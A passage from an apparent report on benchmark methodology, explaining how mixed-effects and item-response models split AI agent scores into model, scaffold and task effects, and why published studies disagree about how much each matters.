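*Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) recommended a more flexible method, the mixed-effects model. It contains fixed effects, which it estimates separately for each condition, and random effects, which it treats as draws from a distribution whose variance it estimates. The random effects are crossed when, for example, every participant responds to the same words. In an invented example, one participant takes 466 milliseconds to respond to a word. The overall average is 522.2, the participant is 26.2 faster than average, responses to the word are 28.3 faster than average, and the remaining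 −2.0 is noise.

This is the same kind of decomposition as in generalizability theory, but the software estimates all the components together by finding the values that make the observed data most probable, so it can use whatever combinations exist. Baayen and colleagues list missing data and categorical outcomes among the weaknesses of the older methods. *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008) also recommends crossed models over analysis of variance, including for outcomes with two possible values.

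### The logistic model

For agents, the outcome is whether model $m$ in scaffold $h$ passes task $i$. Let $p_{mhi}$ be the probability that it does. Hardy and colleagues fit this model to each benchmark:

$$\log\frac{p_{mhi}}{1-p_{mhi}} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_h + \nu_i + \nu_{mh} + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{hi}.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a pass. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%. Equal steps in log-odds therefore add fewer percentage points as the chance of a pass approaches 100%, which accounts for the ceiling. On the right, $\mu$ is the overall level, and each of the other terms has a mean of zero and its own variance component.

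| Term | What it represents | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| $\nu_m$ | The model's general strength | +1.2 |
| $\nu_h$ | The scaffold's general helpfulness | +0.3 |
| $\nu_i$ | How easy the task is | −0.8 |
| $\nu_{mh}$ | How well this model suits this scaffold, such as whether it can use the editing tool | +0.4 |
| $\nu_{mi}$ | How well this model suits this task, such as whether it knows the programming library | −0.2 |
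| $\nu_{hi}$ | How well this scaffold suits this task, such as whether its time limit allows a slow program to finish | +0.1 |

If $\mu$ is −1, these numbers add up to 0, so the agent has a 50% chance of passing. Without the good fit between model and scaffold, the total would be −0.4 and the chance would be 40%.

Chance enters when the probability becomes a pass or a fail, so the formula has no term for it. Equivalently, a latent (unobserved) score equals the log-odds plus a random error, and the result is a pass whenever that score is above zero. The error follows a standard logistic distribution, which has a variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29.

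This 3.29 is fixed by convention rather than estimated from the data. A pass or fail shows only which side of zero the latent score fell on, so doubling every term, including the error, would produce exactly the same results. The model therefore needs a fixed unit of measurement, and the error provides it. This makes the residual the same for every benchmark, however repeatable its results are. If reruns of a benchmark almost always agreed, the other components would be large compared with 3.29. The resulting shares are of the latent variance, and they can differ from shares of the variance in printed scores.

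Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. In the earlier table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by 22 percentage points in both scaffolds, so the interaction was zero. In log-odds, its lead is 0.91 in SWE-Agent (68% to 46%) and 1.33 in HAL Generalist (34% to 12%), so there is some interaction. A reversal of the ranking between scaffolds is safer evidence of an interaction, because the model with the higher percentage also has the higher log-odds.

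In the programming language R, an analyst would type the model like this:

```
pass ~ 1 + (1 | task) + (1 | model) + (1 | scaffold) +
       (1 | task:model) + (1 | task:scaffold) + (1 | model:scaffold)
```

The data should have one row per attempt, so combinations that nobody ran have no rows. The first `1` in the formula stands for the overall level. The term `(1 | model)` gives each model its own adjustment and estimates the variance of those adjustments, and a term with a colon does the same for each pair. The lme4 package fits the formula by maximum likelihood, and brms fits it with Bayesian methods.

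### Fixed or random scaffolds

Most studies have between two and five scaffolds, which is very few for estimating a variance. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* (Gomes, 2022) quotes several ecology and statistics texts that recommend at least five groups. According to *Fixed or random?*, the usual minimum is 5 to 8 groups in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology, and these thresholds seem arbitrary.

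To illustrate the difficulty, the table below gives rough 95% intervals for a variance component, assuming normally distributed effects and no other noise. Real intervals would be wider.

| Data | Independent comparisons | Interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of 2 scaffolds | 1 | 0.2 to 1,000 |
| Averages of 5 scaffolds | 4 | 0.4 to 8 |
| Averages of 13 scaffolds | 12 | 0.5 to 2.7 |
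| Fit of 20 models with 2 scaffolds | 19 | 0.6 to 2.1 |

With two scaffolds, an estimate of how much scaffolds differ in general is nearly worthless. Treating the scaffold as a fixed effect, by replacing `(1 | scaffold)` with `scaffold` in the formula above, avoids this problem. The software then estimates the difference between these two scaffolds only.

Gomes simulated 90,000 datasets with three, five or ten groups and found that the number of groups made little difference to estimates of the fixed effects, but estimates of the variance between groups tended to be too low. He advises that fewer than five groups may be acceptable when that variance is not itself of interest. In a study of scaffolds, the variance can be the main question, so his advice is less reassuring there.

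The fit between model and scaffold, in the last row of the table, is the component that changes model rankings. It is easier to estimate because 20 models provide 19 independent comparisons even with only two scaffolds. A sensible compromise is to treat the scaffold's main effect as fixed and its interaction with the model as random. The estimate still describes only those two scaffolds, though, and if they were similar, rankings would look more stable than they are.

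Another advantage of random effects is partial pooling, as Gomes explains. The software pulls each model's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the model has less data. In the earlier models-by-tasks example, Model A's average was 2 passes above the overall average. Partial pooling reduces this to 1.75 with four tasks and would reduce it to about 1.3 with one. A model with a few lucky runs is therefore less likely to rank at the top.

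### What priors can and cannot supply

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a distribution of values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. Hardy and colleagues used the default brms prior for the standard deviation of each random effect. This prior excludes negative values, allows large ones, and puts half of the probability below about 1.9. It keeps the fit stable when some combinations have very little data.

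However, a prior produces an estimate even when the data contain no information about a component. With this default, the software would then report a standard deviation of about 2.8, the prior's average, along with an interval. A useful check is to compare each estimate with its prior. If the two look alike, the data added no information about that component.

A milder form of the problem affects scaffolds that appear on only one benchmark. A scaffold that does well there may be good in general or may just suit that benchmark. Its own results can't distinguish the two, so the split depends on the prior and on the few scaffolds that ran on several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues combined nine benchmarks, and their 95% interval for the standard deviation of the scaffold effect still runs from 0.06 to 1.74.

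### Disconnected groups

Some comparisons are impossible with any amount of data of the same kind. In this invented leaderboard, no model has run in both scaffolds.

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | |
| Model B | 50% | |
| Model C | | 70% |
| Model D | | 40% |

If the scaffolds are equally good, C is the best model. If scaffold Y adds 20 points to every score, A is the best and C would score 50% in scaffold X. Both explanations fit all four scores, and a thousand more tasks would not distinguish them. The scores support only comparisons within a scaffold, which put A ahead of B and C ahead of D.

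Running Model A in Y would connect the groups. If it scored 80%, Y would appear to add 20 points. But every comparison between the groups would then depend on Model A. If A suited Y unusually well, C and D would look worse than they are. It is safer to run several models in both scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues give the general condition for comparing models. It can be shown as a graph with a dot for each model and each scaffold, and a line between each model and scaffold that have run together. If the effects simply add, two models are comparable when a path connects them. When each vendor's models run only in that vendor's scaffold, the graph has a separate group for each vendor. A random-effects model would still rank all the models together, because it assumes that the scaffolds come from one population and pulls their effects towards a common average. The ranking across vendors would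 then depend on that assumption, because no data connect the groups.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard passes this test. Nine models ran on every benchmark, and the HAL Generalist scaffold ran on eight of the nine benchmarks. The ninth, the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, shares a scaffold only with AssistantBench.

Connections don't solve selective reporting. If developers publish only the combinations that worked well, the missing ones are probably worse than the statistical model would predict. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that partial pooling does not correct for this.

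### Why repeated runs matter

The logistic model has a term for each pairing of model, scaffold and task, but none for the combination of all three. A model may fail a certain task in a certain scaffold every time, as Kimi K3 might on the payments task that OpenHands cut short. With only one run of each combination, such a failure can't be distinguished from bad luck.

Two benchmarks can have the same 50% pass rate but differ in how consistent their runs are. On the first, half of the combinations might always pass and the rest always fail. On the second, every run might have an independent 50% chance of passing. One run of each combination would give similar results on both benchmarks. With two runs of each, the outcomes would always agree on the first benchmark but only about half the time on the second.

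Most combinations in Hardy and colleagues' data have a single run, so they leave the three-way interaction between task, model and scaffold in the residual, along with run-to-run luck. Their reliability estimates barely changed when they added a separate term for the interaction. That is reassuring for rankings, where the interaction and luck both count as error. But anyone deciding whether to pay for reruns needs to separate the two, because reruns average out only the luck. With repeated runs, an analyst can do this by adding `(1 | task:model:scaffold)` to the formula.

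In Terminal-Bench 2.0, each agent attempts each of the 89 tasks at least five times. A reanalysis of its public data covers 52,104 trials and compares all 325 pairs of agent systems. Treating the trials as independent made the confidence intervals half as wide as they should have been.

The reason is that attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. The reanalysis measured this with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 if attempts at one task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. For most agents it was between 0.5 and 0.8. With $n$ tasks and $k$ attempts at each, the trials are worth about as much as

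$$\frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five attempts at 89 tasks make 445 trials, but at these correlations they are worth only 106 to 148. For an agent that passes 65% of the time, the margin of error grows from about 4 points to between 8 and 9. Unlimited attempts would raise the effective number only to between 111 and 178, because there would still be only 89 tasks.

To allow for this, the reanalysis resampled whole tasks with all their attempts and recalculated the scores each time. After this correction, 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart, as were 23% of all pairs. Failing to find a difference with 89 tasks doesn't show that two agents are equally good, so the reanalysis goes too far when it describes that 23% as statistically equivalent. The wider intervals are right only for claims about tasks of this kind in general, because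 a claim about exactly these 89 tasks needs to allow only for variation between runs.

The reanalysis also suggests that the choice of scaffold matters more than the choice among the top agents. Claude Opus 4.5's scores spanned 15 points across four scaffolds and Claude Haiku 4.5's spanned 22 points across two, while the agents ranked fifth to thirteenth were all within 5 points of each other. But neighbours on a leaderboard are close by definition, so almost any other difference will look large by comparison. Gemini 3 Pro's scores also varied by only 4 points across four scaffolds. Because the reanalysis had only one model for each scaffold, every model is a disconnected group, and its results can't distinguish a good scaffold from one that merely suits its model.

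### Adding a model ability to a scaffold ability

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use a simpler model from item response theory, the branch of educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty together. They give each model an ability $\theta_m$, each scaffold an ability $\theta_h$ and each task a difficulty $\beta_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_{mhi}}{1-p_{mhi}} = \theta_m + \theta_h - \beta_i.$$

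This is the earlier logistic model without any of the pair terms. With it, Ge and colleagues can combine leaderboards that share few agent systems but many models and scaffolds, and predict the results of combinations nobody has run. It also implies that if one model is more likely than another to succeed at a task with one scaffold, it is more likely to succeed at that task with every scaffold. If the additive assumption were right, most worries about rankings would disappear.

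The additive model predicts hidden results well. The researchers hid some combinations and measured how often a successful run received a higher predicted probability than a failed one, where guessing would score 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the additive model scored 0.930. Predicting from each task's average pass rate, regardless of the agent, scored 0.852, and a standard item response model that had seen the hidden results scored 0.949. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the corresponding scores were 0.923, 0.839 and 0.935.

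Such scores are a weak test of additivity, since most of the predictive power comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Ge and colleagues compared several ways of combining the two abilities on SWE-bench Verified. Adding them scored 0.939, taking only the larger or only the smaller scored 0.937, and a form of product scored 0.933. Scores that differ so little between a sum and a maximum are unlikely to reveal a moderate interaction.

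The researchers also compared the additive model with a standard one that gives every agent system its own ability. The standard model did better by 0.001 on SWE-bench Verified and no better on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its largest advantages were 0.005 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.004 on GSO, a program optimization benchmark. Both use one scaffold for every model, so differences of this size can arise without any interaction between model and scaffold.

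Sparse data weaken the test further. Of the 72 scaffolds in the combined data, 46 occur only once. If a scaffold has run with only one model, the additive model counts any special fit between the two as part of the scaffold's ability, and so still fits the data easily. In another check, the model abilities correlated at 0.974 with abilities estimated only from runs in Terminus 2, the scaffold in which Terminal-Bench's makers run every model. But both estimates included the Terminus 2 runs, and models had run in only about three scaffolds on average, which Ge and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the high correlation.

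A more direct test is to fit the additive model to a crossed table and look at its errors. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' results for the 63 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4, the strongest contrast was between OpenHands and PI. The predictions below come from fitting the model to the four totals.

| | Solved | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands | 36 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 in PI | 19 | 25 |
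| GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands | 31 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra in PI | 38 | 32 |

The additive model predicts that GPT would lead by 7 tasks in both scaffolds, but GPT trailed by 5 in one and led by 19 in the other. Chance is unlikely to explain all of this error, though the errors elsewhere in the study are probably smaller. Additivity may be a reasonable approximation for predicting an average combination from a large set of models with very different abilities, but it is much less reliable for ranking two leading models. Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may stop holding as more developers train models alongside specialized scaffolds.

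## What shares have studies found, and why do they disagree?

Published figures for the model's share of the variation in agent scores range from under 1% to 58%. Researchers have reported both that the model matters about five times as much as the scaffold and that the scaffold matters nearly eight times as much as the model. Most of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Some included differences between tasks in the total variation, while others averaged them out first. The studies also differed in whether they compared models of very different strength or of similar strength.

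### The figures side by side

Wang and colleagues give the cleanest decomposition of the variance in scores. They ran five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and kept the servers, time limits and tasks the same. Before decomposing the variance, they averaged the scores over the tasks in each group.

| Tasks | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
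| Clinical calculations (32) | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Facts in long patient histories (23) | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Work on clinical data (28) | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Hospital administration in a browser (24) | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

The scaffold mattered most when agents had to search a long history. Reruns mattered most on the clinical data tasks. Even the best agent passed only about a tenth of them, so one lucky pass noticeably changed its score.

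*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, with eight models, 54 benchmarks and 6,627 tasks. The researchers ran each model three times in Terminus-2 and three times in its maker's own scaffold. Adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they estimated how much each model and scaffold raised or lowered the score. The best and worst models were 45.1 points apart, and the best and worst scaffolds were 8.7 points apart, a ratio of 5.2.

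Hardy and colleagues combined nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found far smaller shares, 3.2% for the model and 4.0% for the scaffold. The table adds four results from studies discussed earlier for other reasons. Wang and colleagues quote the figures for two of these studies, Starace's and the position paper by Zhang and colleagues.

| Study | Models and scaffolds | Result | Do task or benchmark differences count in the total? |
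|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5 models, 5 scaffolds | Model 57.5%, scaffold 12.4%, interaction 11.9% | No |
| Hardy and colleagues | 54 models, 13 scaffolds, many gaps | Model 3.2%, scaffold 4.0%, interaction 0.8% | Yes |
| Audit of τ-bench | 3 models, 4 scaffolds | Model 0.8%, scaffold 2.9% | Yes |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding* | 5 models, 4 scaffolds | Scaffold 0.5%, benchmark 15.1% | Yes |
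| Shi and colleagues | 8 models, 2 scaffolds each | Model range 5.2 times the scaffold range | No |
| Zhang and colleagues' position paper | 3 models, 3 scaffolds | Scaffold variance 7.8 times the model variance | No |
| Starace, on GAIA | Several of each | Gaps of up to 28 points between scaffolds | No |

### Task difficulty in the total

Each share depends on the total being divided, so that total is the first thing to check. Hardy and colleagues divided up the variance of single attempts, and differences in difficulty between tasks and benchmarks accounted for nearly 60% of it. Those differences don't affect the ranking, but they make every other share look small. Shi and colleagues found that benchmark difficulty accounted for about 75% of the variance in their scores before they adjusted for it, which would have left at most about a quarter for everything else.

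A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a leaderboard reports each agent's average over 100 tasks from one benchmark. Task difficulty doesn't affect the differences between agents, because they all face the same tasks. Averaging also reduces the variance from anything else that changes from task to task, including luck, to a hundredth of its original size. The right-hand column applies this calculation to Hardy and colleagues' estimates, counting a model's or scaffold's special strength on that benchmark as part of its own effect.

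| Source | Share for a single attempt | Share after averaging 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.7% | 32% |
| Scaffold | 7.1% | 49% |
| Model-scaffold interaction | 2.4% | 17% |
| Fit with particular tasks, and chance | 26.3% | 2% |
| Difficulty of tasks and benchmarks | 59.6% | Drops out |

The model's share rises from about 5% to about a third without any change in the data, so the low figure in the first column does not prove that models hardly matter. Likewise, the 0.8% in the τ-bench audit and the scaffold's 0.5% in *Safety Under Scaffolding* do not prove that the factors they describe hardly matter.

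The recalculated scaffold share is still four times the 12% that Wang and colleagues found. Part of the gap is probably real, since the Holistic Agent Leaderboard typically pairs a specialised scaffold with a general-purpose one, while Wang and colleagues compared five general-purpose products. The rest may come from the statistics.

### Different estimates from the same data

Hardy and colleagues analysed each benchmark with five methods. These are the shares for the short version of SWE-bench Verified.

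| Method | Model | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, maximum likelihood | 5.6% | 24.6% |
| Linear model, Bayesian | 2.7% | 64.5% |
| Logistic model, maximum likelihood | 27.2% | 10.3% |
| Logistic model, Bayesian | 14.2% | 26.0% |
| Distances between scores | 11.9% | 7.3% |

Depending on the analysis, a researcher could use this benchmark to report that the scaffold matters more than twenty times as much as the model, or less than half as much. The leaderboard has only two scaffolds for it, and only two of the 24 models ran in both. With so little data, a Bayesian analysis can't rule out a very large scaffold effect, and these unlikely values raise its average estimate. The linear models treat a pass or a fail as an ordinary number and count much of the resulting scatter as noise.

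Hardy and colleagues prefer the Bayesian logistic method because it shows how uncertain the answer is. They also advise comparing several methods and, if the largest source differs between them, concluding that the benchmark has too little data to identify it. That seems right, and it applies to their own headline comparison. In the combined data, the scaffold's share is slightly larger than the model's with the Bayesian logistic method (4.0% versus 3.2%) but smaller with maximum likelihood (2.0% versus 3.3%). They put the probability that the scaffold's variance is really larger than the model's at about 50%. With the maximum-likelihood estimates, the 100-task calculation gives the model 42% and the scaffold 37%.

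The model's share doesn't depend much on any one model. When Hardy and colleagues removed each of the 54 models in turn and repeated the maximum-likelihood analysis, the model's share stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%. The scaffold's share varied more, from 0.8% to 3.7%, when they removed each pairing of a benchmark and a scaffold in turn.

### How different the models are

A study that includes a very weak model will find that models matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues happen to provide a good test of this, because they report one measure both for all five models and for the three they treat as the main ones. The measure is a ratio of two averages. The top is the variance from changing the scaffold while keeping the model, and the bottom is the variance from changing the model while keeping the scaffold. In terms of the shares, it equals

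$$\frac{\text{scaffold} + \text{interaction}}{\text{model} + \text{interaction}}.$$

For the long patient histories, this ratio is (25.4 + 14.4) / (47.4 + 14.4) = 0.64. A ratio below 1 means that changing the model moved scores more than changing the scaffold did.

| Tasks | All five models | Three main models |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Long patient histories | 0.64 | 1.45 |
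| Clinical data | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Browser work | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Leaving out two models, Nemotron-3.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash, more than doubled the ratio for the patient histories, which reversed the conclusion, and more than quadrupled it for the calculations. These two models were mostly weaker on these tasks, so the remaining three were closer together. The ratio hardly changed for browser work because Qwen3.6 was far ahead of the other two remaining models in every scaffold, so the models still differed a lot.

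This largely explains the two most extreme results. Zhang and colleagues' position paper reports a ratio of 7.8 on the same measure, but they chose three models that were nearly tied on a public leaderboard, so the denominator was bound to be small. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose models of widely varying ability, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a large gap between the best and worst was equally predictable.

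The ratio of 5.2 also favours the model because it compares ranges, and the range of eight models tends to be wider than the range of four scaffolds even if the typical differences are equal. The study also counts any special fit between a maker's models and its scaffold as part of the scaffold's own effect, because only GPT models ran in Codex, only Claude models in Claude Code and only Gemini models in Gemini CLI.

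Each ratio depends on which models the study compared, so neither applies to agents in general. Someone deciding whether to pay for a frontier model instead of a small one should look at studies that compare a wide range of models. For that choice, Shi and colleagues are probably right that the model matters much more than the scaffold. Someone choosing between two leading models should look at a study of similarly capable models, where the scaffold can easily matter more.

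The choice of scaffolds likewise affects the scaffold side of the comparison. According to Wang and colleagues, the three scaffolds that Zhang and colleagues tested were configurations of a single scaffold, yet they still produced the largest ratio, which suggests that the models were very close.

### Who gets the interaction

In the medical study, the interaction was about as large as the scaffold's own effect. Wang and colleagues attribute both to the scaffold, which brings its share of the variance to about a quarter. It would be equally valid to add the interaction to the model's 58%, which would bring the model's share to 69%. The interaction belongs to both the model and the scaffold, and the ratio above counts it twice.

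Scaffold-related variance counts as signal when ranking agent systems and as error when ranking models. Hardy and colleagues calculated reliability both ways. Their main figures describe 22 benchmarks, but they give estimates for individual benchmarks only for the nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
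| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Every benchmark ranks agent systems very reliably, but only two rank models with a reliability above 0.75. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability most on τ-bench Airline, which has only 50 tasks, but only by 0.097. More tasks would add almost nothing on USACO, which already has 307.

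These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues report an inter-scaffold reliability of 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). The intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that benchmarks differ in how much the scaffold affects the ranking. There is much less evidence about where any benchmark in the middle of the table belongs.

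A low figure may also reflect models that were nearly equal at that kind of task. Absolute scores are even less reliable. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the reliability of absolute scores is close to zero on several benchmarks, so a claim that a model has passed a fixed threshold needs much better evidence than a claim that it beat another model.

### Pooling benchmarks

Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks may make a general ranking of models more reliable, even if adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't. A model may have an advantage on one benchmark that it lacks on others, and using several benchmarks averages out such advantages. Hardy and colleagues project that reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine.

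It could also save a lot of money. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, and they estimate that an even spread of tasks would be about as reliable for $19,000. With 14 tasks from each benchmark, the cost would fall to $8,144 and the reliability to about 0.71. They checked this by repeatedly drawing small samples of tasks. Rankings based on 15 tasks per benchmark had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking and put the same model first 83% of the time. This check is a little generous because the full ranking includes the sampled tasks. It also tests only agreement with the full ranking, which could itself favour the wrong model.

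A better test is to compare the results with benchmarks outside the analysis. Hardy and colleagues did this using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Their estimates of each model's general strength, which adjust for scaffolds and benchmarks, had an average τ of 0.79 with four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the scores. The adjusted estimates agreed more closely with all four, but three of the comparisons used only six or seven models, and none of the four improvements was clearly distinguishable from chance.

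The gain from pooling depends on which benchmarks are included. CORE-Bench Hard separates strong models from weak ones more than any other benchmark, and the reliability of the pooled ranking fell most when Hardy and colleagues left it out. The projection is also about ability across very different tasks, so a company that only wants a coding agent has little reason to include web browsing scores in the average.

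Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that pooling may be less necessary. Among their eight models in Terminus-2, a single dimension of general ability explained 73.7% of the variation across 54 benchmarks, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, by contrast, rankings on SWE-bench Verified Mini were almost uncorrelated with those on τ-bench Airline (0.02) and negatively correlated with those on AssistantBench (−0.40). The range of models probably explains much of this difference too. Shi and colleagues' models include GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.6, which differ enough in ability to score differently on nearly any benchmark, while the Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists several reasoning settings of the same model as separate entries and mixes results from different scaffolds.

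### Small averages that hide large effects

A scaffold can have no average effect and still affect individual models' results. Shi and colleagues selected 82 especially hard tasks from their collection and tested nine models on them. Seven of the nine ran in both Claude Code and Terminus-2. The table converts those seven models' pass rates into numbers of tasks solved.

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus-2 | Difference |
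|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 | 13 | +4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Total | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The models solved the same total number of tasks in both scaffolds, so the scaffold's share of the variance is zero. The model's share is about 95%, and the remaining 5% is interaction and chance. But Opus solved nearly a third more tasks in Claude Code than in Terminus-2, while Kimi and MiniMax solved fewer. MiniMax solved two more tasks than DeepSeek in Terminus-2 but one fewer in Claude Code.

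Each model tried each task only once, so luck could account for any of these differences, but the variance shares would be the same if they were all real. A main effect is an average over models, so some models' gains cancel others' losses. The interaction term includes these gains and losses, but its share looks small here because Opus's large lead over the other models makes the total variance large. Among the six weaker models alone, the same few tasks would account for a much larger share of the variance.

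*Safety Under Scaffolding* reports such a case. The scaffold accounted for only 0.5% of the variance overall, but changing it moved two of the models' results in opposite directions. A developer who concluded from the 0.5% that a model could be tested for safety in one scaffold and deployed in another could be wrong about either of those two models. The paper's estimate of reliability is also too uncertain to rule out this error.

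Scaffold effects can also cancel out across tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models do in which tasks they suit, so two scaffolds may solve about the same number of tasks but not the same ones. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern across benchmarks. When they added the makers' own scaffolds to their analysis, a second dimension appeared that explained 10.1% of the variation and separated every run in Terminus-2 from every run in another scaffold. This fits the small average difference they found between scaffolds if the choice of scaffold raises scores on some benchmarks and lowers them on others.

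### Which parts of a scaffold matter

Individual components of a scaffold can also help one model without helping another. Wang and colleagues built an experimental scaffold with three components that they could change separately. The first summarises older parts of the history when it gets too long. The second keeps a written plan in the model's context. The third lists all the tools directly, instead of making the model search for a tool and then call it through a general-purpose command. The table shows how the share of browser tasks solved changed.

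| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Change without summaries | −0.39 | −0.17 |
| Change without the plan | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Change with tools behind a search | 0.00 | −0.15 |

Qwen needed only the summaries. GPT-OSS solved almost nothing when any one of the three components was missing, so the losses from removing each one add up to far more than its full score of 0.18. Dividing that score among the components would make no sense, because each was close to necessary.

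The behavior recorded in the run logs explains most of this. Without summaries, the history exceeded the limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 browser runs. Without a plan, GPT-OSS gave up after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5. When the models had to search for tools, both tended to find the right one and then call it by name, which the scaffold rejected. Qwen's score on browser tasks did not fall in this setup, but it used three times as many tokens on the calculations to get the same score.

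The effect of the summaries depends heavily on the test conditions. Wang and colleagues set a low limit on the length of the history so that summaries would be needed. With the models' normal limits, the ordinary scaffolds produced a summary in only 2% to 5% of runs. Removing a component that acts in 5% of runs can't change the average score by more than 5 points, however useful it is in those runs. Summaries would therefore appear worthless in a study of short tasks and essential in a study of very long ones.

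Results from one model don't always carry over to another, even in the same scaffold. Turning off the tool search in the Hermes scaffold raised Qwen's score from 0.17 to 0.50 on 12 browser tasks. After the same change, GPT-OSS used the browser in every run, up from 3 of 24, but still solved none of the tasks.

### Answer rates, accuracy and cost

Part of the scaffold's share comes from runs that never produce an answer. On the calculations, Qwen's answer rate ranged from 46% to 100% depending on the scaffold. On questions it answered in every scaffold, its average score ranged only from 0.10 to 0.16. Wang and colleagues tested five models on the calculations and the patient histories. In nine of the ten comparisons, the answer rate varied more across scaffolds than the average score on questions the model always answered.

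That comparison is slightly exaggerated. Scores on the calculations were too low to vary much, and a rise from 0.10 to 0.16 is sizeable. Wang and colleagues also worked out how much each factor contributes to the variation in the final score, which is a fairer measure. By that measure, the answer rate accounts for 61% in the median case and is the larger factor in seven of the ten cases. GPT-OSS on the patient histories is a clear exception. Even on questions it answered in every scaffold, its accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.85.

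The answer rate also depends on the time limit. Qwen in the ZeroClaw scaffold ran out of time in 50 of its 96 calculation runs. Averaged over the five models, the gap in answer rates between scaffolds on these tasks was 49 percentage points after 15 minutes and 29 points after an hour, so some of it reflects speed. Results also depend on where graders look for answers. Agents gave 14% of their calculation answers and 17% of their patient-history answers only in the closing message, not in the required file. Wang and colleagues accepted these answers, but grading only the file would have changed the ranking of scaffolds.

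Scaffolds differ much more in token use than in accuracy. In the medical study, the scaffold that used the most tokens typically used 2.6 times as many as the one that used the fewest, with the same model and kind of task. The most accurate scaffold also used the fewest tokens in only 3 of 20 cases. The same contrast between token use and accuracy was more extreme in Vats and Golev's study of coding agents.

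Shi and colleagues report both a pass rate and a cost for all nine models on the 82 hard tasks, so the two outcomes can be compared directly. The table breaks down the variance using two scaffold conditions. The first is each maker's own scaffold, or Claude Code for the models that ran there, and the second is Terminus-2. The table uses the logarithm of cost so that a doubling counts the same for a cheap model as for an expensive one.

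| Source | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 93% | 56% |
| Scaffold | 1% | 27% |
| Interaction and chance | 6% | 17% |

Running Kimi K2.6 on all 82 tasks cost $191 in Claude Code and $33 in Terminus-2, although it solved two fewer tasks in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $269 in Claude Code and $293 in Terminus-2. Shi and colleagues note that Claude Code made little use of discounts for repeated text when it ran models through OpenRouter, which hosted Kimi and five of the other models. Part of the scaffold's 27% therefore comes from billing.

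## How much of a score comes from the human-written strategy?

Strategy text can raise an agent's score by more than 20 points or hardly change it. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the text contains something the model doesn't already know and couldn't easily find out. To measure the effect, researchers have to change the text while keeping the model and scaffold fixed.

### Four comparisons

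The simplest comparison is with no text at all. The refund shop could run its agent with and without a playbook for handling complaints, and the difference in score would be the playbook's total effect. But a long prompt can affect a model whatever its content, for example by filling up the context or by making the model take more steps. A filler text of equal length with no useful content separates the two effects. If $S$ is the score,

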